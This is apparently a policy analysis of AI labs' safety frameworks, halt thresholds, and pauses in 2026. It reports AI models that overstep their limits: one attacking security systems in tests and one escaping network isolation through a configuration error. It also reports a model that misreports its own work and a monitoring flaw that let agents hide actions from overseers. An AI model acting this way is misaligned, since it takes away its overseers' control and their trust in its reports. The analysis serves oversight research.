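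If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of getting past Astra's refusals, an attacker who made ten attempts would have about a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI has other systems that detect and block misuse, so the real risk should be lower. But readers of the post can't tell whether OpenAI had required 90 percent or had wanted 99 percent and accepted less. OpenAI said it would give more detail in Astra's system card.

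AI Lab Watch had criticised the April 2025 framework on similar grounds, arguing that it "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI didn't state the level of assurance its safeguards had to provide. The August and September posts only partly address this criticism.

The results on Astra's own behaviour are easier to interpret. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in and gave models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, attempted an attack in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. Outsiders can see that this is a large improvement without knowing the pass mark, though it shows only how Astra behaved in simulated conditions.

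### Two possible causes of the August pause

Astra took no part in the Hugging Face break-in, but the incident came so soon before the Astra finding that outsiders can't separate the effects of the two. On 18 August, OpenAI cited both as reasons for strengthening its safeguards. On 1 September, it said the two-week pause came after the Hugging Face incident and mentioned Astra only as one of the models affected.

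OpenAI's remarks to reporters on 18 August didn't settle the matter. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company as saying the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But Mia Glaese, OpenAI's head of research, said everything the company was doing was intended to prevent another incident like the one involving Hugging Face, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI has strengthened isolation and network controls after the Hugging Face incident*.

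The dates suggest that the incident was the initial cause of the pause. OpenAI described the two-week pause in the past tense on 18 August. If the pause was over by then, it began no later than 4 August, at least two days before OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical capability. That conclusion therefore can't have started the pause, although early test results may already have worried the staff.

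OpenAI tied some measures directly to the threshold. Once it suspected that Astra was Critical, it extended required monitoring from RL training and evaluations to all use of Astra with tools, and applied its strictest security rules to the model. The threshold probably made the restrictions on Astra tighter and kept some work paused for longer, but the break-in alone may have been enough to cause the two-week pause.

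### What the restrictions cost

OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no total. Its most specific figure is for monitoring, which adds roughly 20 percent to the inference compute (the computing power used to run models) of the work being monitored, though this varies substantially between workloads. The overhead on OpenAI's total computing is smaller because the figure covers only monitored work.

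Forlini reports outside estimates that OpenAI spent $4 million to $15 million on computing to investigate the Hugging Face attack. This was a cost of the incident and doesn't measure what OpenAI lost by delaying Astra. OpenAI kept working on customer products and other research during the pause, which limited the damage to its business.

A developer that accepts a small cost won't necessarily accept a large one. If, in the numerical model, the partial pause cost OpenAI 1 and a complete halt would have cost 10, a developer with R = 2 and h = 0 would accept the partial pause to keep its promise, but would break the promise if keeping it required a complete halt. Outsiders can therefore infer from the August restrictions that OpenAI placed at least a modest value on its reputation, on safety or on both, but not that it would have stopped for six months.

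### The September pause

OpenAI soon paused again, this time without a capability threshold triggering the pause. On 20 September, a research model that wasn't supposed to have internet access exploited a configuration error and got answers from an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped RL training and internal inference on its frontier models and resumed both on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

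This pause seems to have been broader than the restrictions OpenAI attributed to Astra's capabilities. That makes it more plausible that the Hugging Face incident would have led to a pause in August even if OpenAI had never published a Critical threshold.

The September incident is also evidence about the standard under which OpenAI had restarted its largest run three weeks earlier. A model got through the network isolation that OpenAI had just strengthened. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI's monitoring did catch the model. But outsiders couldn't have found the gap in the isolation by reading OpenAI's general description of its controls.

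OpenAI used the pause to have teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. They found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training. It reported the restart on 23 October, about three weeks after the event. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had reported weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified the fixes.

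### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

At the end of September, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to the model it had just released. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said Astra "didn't quite meet the bar", according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). Astra wasn't always honest about what it had done and sometimes acted without the user's permission. It was not the model involved in the September incident.

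The decision was about alignment, and nobody outside the company could have predicted it from a capability threshold. The two may be connected, because OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour in a Critical model. A successor to Astra would presumably be Critical too, and a tendency to exceed its permissions would make it harder to safeguard. But Jain described a standard for releasing products to users, which she called "an extremely high bar" in remarks quoted in LBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of latest model amid safety concerns*. She didn't present the decision as a finding under the framework.

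The cancellation is also weak evidence of how much OpenAI would sacrifice for safety. A model that misreports its own work is a worse product, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to withhold it. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi praises the company for cancelling the release and being open about it, and notes that Sam Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business. OpenAI also hoped to train further models from the same base, so it didn't lose all the work. But thezvi thought the cancellation left Anthropic in a strong position, which suggests that OpenAI did give something up.

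The September pause and the cancelled release suggest that OpenAI will sometimes hold back even when no published threshold requires it. This is somewhat reassuring about the company, but it makes the threshold look less important. If OpenAI responds mainly to incidents and its own alignment tests, a government that watches only for Critical designations will miss many of the times the company slows down.

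### The unfinished rewrite

OpenAI's plan to revise its framework became public on 18 August, eleven days after OpenAI first suspected that Astra was Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was already in progress. The new version had apparently not appeared by early November. OpenAI's post of 1 September still linked to the April 2025 framework, and OpenAI's *Safety* page lists no replacement among its posts from 7 October to 9 November. The halt clause therefore still seems to apply as written, including to biology and self-improvement.

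The timing of the rewrite looks suspicious at first. Using the percentages from the earlier illustration, an observer who knew only that a revision began close to the threshold, and not whether the revision would loosen or tighten it, would put the chance of temptation at 78 percent.

But OpenAI had expected since April 2025 to update the framework before any model reached Critical, so it might well have been revising the text around this time anyway. If so, outsiders could infer nothing from the timing, and the chance of temptation would fall back to one half.

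OpenAI didn't finish the update before Astra reached Critical, so it had to apply the old text. A company determined to escape the clause would have changed it first, so this counts in OpenAI's favour, but only slightly, because the old text left it so much room to continue.

Its later posts suggest what the new framework might contain. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally this would be a safety case, meaning a detailed, evidence-backed argument that the risks are acceptable. OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify these practices. According to The Insider, by November OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research task in which a model acts as an agent.

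Such a rule could be stricter than a halt threshold, because OpenAI couldn't continue training until someone had made an adequate safety case for doing so, whereas the April 2025 clause lets it continue until it finds that a model is Critical. However, OpenAI would be approving its own arguments, and it calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". If it replaced its thresholds with private safety cases, outsiders would also lose announcements like the one on 1 September, from which they at least learned how capable Astra was.

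It is unclear how independent the approval would be within the company. In its November post on managing risk, OpenAI wrote that decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas the April 2025 framework makes the group responsible for assessing safeguards. The newer wording might mean only that routine decisions don't need the group's attention, or it could mean that the group has a smaller role. It is also disputed whether OpenAI still has its team for assessing catastrophic risks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, writes that the Financial Times reported the team's disbandment in July, but that OpenAI says the team remains.

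When the new framework appears, it can be judged partly by what it requires if a model becomes capable of fully automated AI research before OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. It could require a halt until the safeguards are working, which would close the loophole in the old wording, or it could let training continue whenever OpenAI's leadership accepts a safety case.

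## Ways to bind a developer's later decisions

A stricter halt clause in OpenAI's next framework would achieve little if the company could rewrite it as soon as another model came close to triggering it. In the numerical model, a developer that has met its trigger halts only if its net cost of halting, C − h, is no greater than R and no greater than A. Outsiders can therefore try to make amendments more costly, make the trigger harder to overlook, or lower the net cost of halting. A government can also decide for the developer whether to halt.

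### Slower and more visible amendments

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has to wait before loosening a threshold. Anthropic comes closest to requiring approval from a body that management doesn't control, but its board only has to consult that body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. OpenAI's board can reverse an amendment, but its approval isn't required beforehand.

A notice period would raise A directly. Suppose a full halt would last ten months and cost the developer 1 a month, and amending its threshold would cost it 2 in lost trust. If a looser threshold takes effect four months after it is announced, a developer that has already reached its current threshold must halt for those four months, so A rises from 2 to 6. With R = 12 and C = 10, as in the earlier table, only low-risk developers would then publish. An eight-month notice period would raise A to 10, which equals C, so the developer would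 gain nothing by amending instead of halting.

A developer that expects to reach the threshold could give notice early and avoid most of this burden. But that notice would give outsiders a useful warning, months ahead, that the developer wanted a looser threshold.

The delay should apply only to loosening, since nobody benefits from waiting for a stricter threshold. Someone then has to decide which changes count as loosening, and many revisions loosen some parts of a threshold while tightening others. A regulator could adopt Zhu's rule of treating these mixed changes as loosening, which would have delayed Anthropic's rewrite of its threshold for novel biological weapons. An independent body could waive the delay if it agreed that the old wording had applied to a harmless model. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have such a rule.

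Zhu's own proposal, a duty to list every material change and its direction, would raise A by making changes easier to notice. Anthropic already comes close when it publishes marked-up copies, but readers can miss what is in them. In May 2025, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* reported that the company's version history didn't flag the removal of its promise to define ASL-4 before reaching ASL-3. A marked-up copy linked from the same page did discuss the change, which the article acknowledged only in an update after publication. If a reporter investigating that promise could overlook this, most customers and investors would too. Outsiders can also track some changes themselves, as the nonprofit Midas Project does by logging edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones.

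### Evaluators inside the company

Higher penalties for breaching or amending a threshold don't help if the developer never finds that a model has reached it. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic's arrangement began in October with six people from METR. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, but Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will study whether models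 try to undermine the methods that keep them under control. The two arrangements differ in how much freedom they give the evaluators:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers, according to the task |
| Limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture | Access only within an agreed scope |
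| What staff tell the evaluators | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague, within the same limits | Apollo may publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them in narrow, predefined categories | OpenAI may request them for confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion |
| Response to redactions | METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified | Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions |

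Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, and OpenAI can't request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. These terms are much better than what Stelling and colleagues found in 2025, when none of the twelve frameworks promised not to interfere with outside testers' findings. But thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that access limited to particular tasks falls short of what Altman pledged. He still welcomes the agreements, which OpenAI signed voluntarily.

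Evaluators have little protection if a company wants to remove them. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. But AI companies choose their evaluators, whereas a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners. Anthropic requires evaluators to have expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish, but none of these conditions stops it from ending the arrangement. OpenAI may not need to dismiss anyone, because its pilots are short and it could decline to renew an agreement after a damaging report. Apollo's pilot lasts four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one of six weeks.

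OpenAI's first assessments also concern alignment and safeguards, not whether a model has reached a capability threshold, so OpenAI would still decide by itself whether its next model was Critical. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. That review bears more directly on a threshold, but SecureBio has the lowest of three levels of access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

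A separate METR study shows how redactions can hide the most important part of a finding. On 5 November, METR reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's threshold for AI research also refers to a doubling, though against a different baseline, and it applies only if automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying "We redacted a lot". The redacted material included exactly what was driving the acceleration, which he feared would show other companies how to go faster. This is a serious reason, but the public still can't see most of the evidence about why progress sped up. METR did publish its conclusion that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training on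 its own.

Evaluators can be useful without catching every missed trigger. In the earlier example with R = 7, a developer could avoid the trigger half the time, so 43 percent of high-risk developers published. If evaluators cut the chance of avoidance below about 29 percent, a high-risk developer would expect to lose more than 3 by publishing, and only low-risk developers would publish. Evaluators would expose a breach by a developer with C = 10 that met the trigger, but they wouldn't prevent it, because the developer would lose only 7 by carrying on.

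### Pausing together

Halting alone hurts a developer mainly because its rivals keep going. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while OpenAI and Anthropic were both holding back some of their work.

The 2023 paper *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that developers halt together. Each developer tests its models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain work, and the other developers pause related work once they learn of the result. Developers then analyse the capability and take precautions, and resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

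The paper describes four versions of the scheme. In the first, pausing is voluntary and depends on public pressure. In the second, developers agree in advance to pause under certain conditions. In the third, a single auditor tests several developers' models, and the developers all agree to pause if any model fails. In the fourth, the law requires testing and pausing. The first version does little to reassure a developer that its rivals will stop. A shared auditor helps more, because each developer can rely on the same findings about the others' models, but someone still has to check that the developers have paused.

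A developer may halt without being certain that its rivals will keep the agreement. Suppose R = 8, and halting costs the developer 4 if the others halt too and 10 if they don't. If it has to decide before knowing what they will do, it will still halt if it thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that they will keep the agreement, because its expected cost is then at most 8.

### How a cheaper halt changes the signal

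With R = 8 and C = 10, only low-risk developers publish a threshold, and they would not halt if they reached it. If a shared halt cuts C to 4, they would halt as promised. But a high-risk developer's expected loss from publishing also falls, from 4.8 to 2.4, so it now publishes with probability 0.25. Making the promise easier to keep therefore makes it weaker evidence about the developer, and outsiders' confidence that a publisher is low-risk falls from 100 to 80 percent.

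| Halting cost C, with R = 8 | High-risk developers that publish | Chance that a publisher is low-risk | What a publisher does if it meets the trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | None | 100% | Carries on |
| 6 | None | 100% | Halts |
| 4 | 25% | 80% | Halts |
| 2 | All | 50% | Halts |

A moderate reduction avoids this trade-off. At C = 6, C is low enough that a developer would keep its promise to halt, but high enough to deter a high-risk developer from publishing one. Outsiders don't know C, so nobody could aim for this range with much confidence. A government that mainly wants dangerous models stopped might prefer C = 2 anyway, because every developer would then promise to halt and would do so.

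These figures assume that each developer halts only because of its own models. If one developer's failed test stops everyone, outsiders learn even less from a developer's decision to join the scheme. Suppose a low-risk developer has a 10 percent chance of meeting the trigger and a high-risk one has an independent 60 percent chance. There is a 64 percent chance that at least one will meet it, and both must then pause. Because they face the same chance of a pause, outsiders can't tell them apart by their willingness to join. The low-risk developer might also resent pausing so often because of its rival.

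### Limits based on perplexity

Developers that want to halt at the same point need a shared measure of how advanced their models are. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. To calculate perplexity, a developer takes the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on that the model gave to the n tokens that actually came next:

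log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average negative natural log of the probabilities a model gave to the tokens that actually appeared. If a model gives two successive tokens probabilities of 50 percent and 12.5 percent, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had chosen evenly among four options each time. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

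The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports OpenAI's log-perplexity scores as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, a model began solving open mathematics problems. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a limit they won't cross until they can monitor AI behaviour better. One possible milestone is a successor to the current monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct.

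Perplexity is attractive as an early limit because a developer can measure it before knowing which dangerous abilities to test for. But scores from different companies are hard to compare. OpenAI tests its models on held-out parts of its own internal code, which outsiders can't see, and another company's test text may be easier or harder to predict.

Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of 25 percent. The first treats the word as one token and has a loss of 1.39 per token. The second splits it into two tokens, gives each a probability of 50 percent, and has a loss of 0.69 per token. The second model looks far better, although both predict the word equally well. Developers could remove this distortion by measuring the loss per character of a shared test text, as long as they all kept that text out of their training data.

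The other weakness, which is harder to fix, is that perplexity measures pretraining, and later training can make a model much more capable without lowering its score. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A perplexity limit would have missed nearly all the progress in between. It could also encourage developers to put more effort into the later stages of training, which is why Pachocki wants to combine perplexity with other measurements.

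Outsiders may have learned more from the published scores than they would have from another threshold. OpenAI disclosed that its models were approaching a range in which it expected new and unpredictable capabilities, and Pachocki warned of rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. In the numerical model, a developer can't give such a warning by publishing a halt threshold. The disclosure also gave rivals a clearer view of OpenAI's progress, which probably put the company at some disadvantage.

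The proposal isn't yet a commitment. Pachocki didn't specify the first limit or say when it might take effect, according to Mint, and no other developer had agreed to a limit when he published the proposal.

### The proposals of 30 November

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, extended the idea on 30 November in a post titled "People must remain in control of the future". They argued that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if it became too much smarter than people. They therefore proposed that developers agree on limits and demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could rise as safeguards improved, and the first should depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

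OpenAI also used its September pause to argue for common standards. It said the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards. In the model, common standards would lower C. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the post doesn't explain where the first limit would be, who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that crossed it. The post also gives governments no specific role.

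A few hours earlier, Amodei had proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and limits on the overall pace of progress. His proposal focuses much more on enforcement. Public agencies or licensed third parties would test models and could block their training or deployment, and companies would have to meet safety standards before moving to more capable models.

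The speed limit would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help develop its successor. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, quotes Amodei as comparing it to "a control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the reaction from running away. A 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations a year in which each model helped build the next, however quickly companies could train them.

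Anthropic has begun a shorter trial of its own. According to Freedom Bunker, when the company trains a model that advances the frontier, it waits 14 days before letting that model help with research on later ones, though the model may do safety work in the meantime. A 14-day wait would allow up to 26 generations a year, so for now the trial is more useful for working out the procedure than for slowing development. The wait applies whether or not the model is found to be dangerous, which removes one of the usual ways a developer can avoid a halt. But Anthropic still decides which models advance the frontier and which research counts as safety work, and nothing legally prevents it from ending the trial.

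In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that the legislative version would be strict enough. He worries that a company determined to evade the rules could produce a report that met the letter of the law. He wants Anthropic to explain what would give testing and auditing real force. Embedded evaluators might help to judge the reports, although he thinks the companies' promise of employee-like access has already weakened in practice.

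### The antitrust objection

Competition law generally prohibits rivals from agreeing to restrict what they sell. An agreement to withhold better AI models would do this, even if the companies made it for safety. *Coordinated Pausing* singles out antitrust law as an obstacle to its scheme. American courts don't automatically accept a safety justification. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it could ban competitive bidding because low bids would lead to dangerous work.

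This suspicion is reasonable, because a joint halt could protect the leading companies' profits by giving them a respectable excuse not to compete, and those companies could set terms that smaller rivals would struggle to meet. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, similarly argues that Amodei's proposed law would let incumbents write the rules and shut others out.

The legal risk depends on the form of the scheme. A company that pauses without an understanding with its rivals is probably safe. An agreement among developers carries the most risk, and routing it through a common auditor might not change that. A legal duty to pause largely avoids the problem, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of bargaining with one another.

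### Halts required by law

A halt required by law would apply to every developer, whatever it believed about the risk. Outsiders would learn nothing about those beliefs from a company's compliance, but they wouldn't need to know them. Existing laws in California and New York penalise developers for departing from frameworks they write themselves. If the law set the threshold instead, a developer could loosen it only by persuading legislators to change it. An agency with the power to block a model would constrain developers more, since they couldn't accept a fine and carry on.

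Amodei had already called for mandatory testing in June, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. Some politicians and critics want stronger limits. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes a bill by Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders that would permanently ban superintelligent AI. The ban would still require a definition of superintelligence and someone to decide when a model met it.

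An agency would depend on developers for much of its evidence, so it would need inspectors with at least the access METR has at Anthropic. Governments can also be time inconsistent. One that passed a strict law might want to waive it when a domestic company was about to overtake a foreign rival. Le Pogam's main complaint about Amodei's essay is that it discusses at length how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could shut it down. Courts could limit an agency's discretion, and a law could require the agency to publish its reasons for any waiver.

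The United States had a voluntary agreement instead. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It sets out four layers of oversight and relies on the industry to regulate itself. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. A company that broke it might anger the President or its customers, if they cared about the breach, and that would add to R.

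The Accord may even have made it easier for OpenAI to do less than it had promised. In November, OpenAI said its four assessment agreements supported its commitments under the Accord, a claim thezvi finds plausible. OpenAI didn't mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge of employee-level access.
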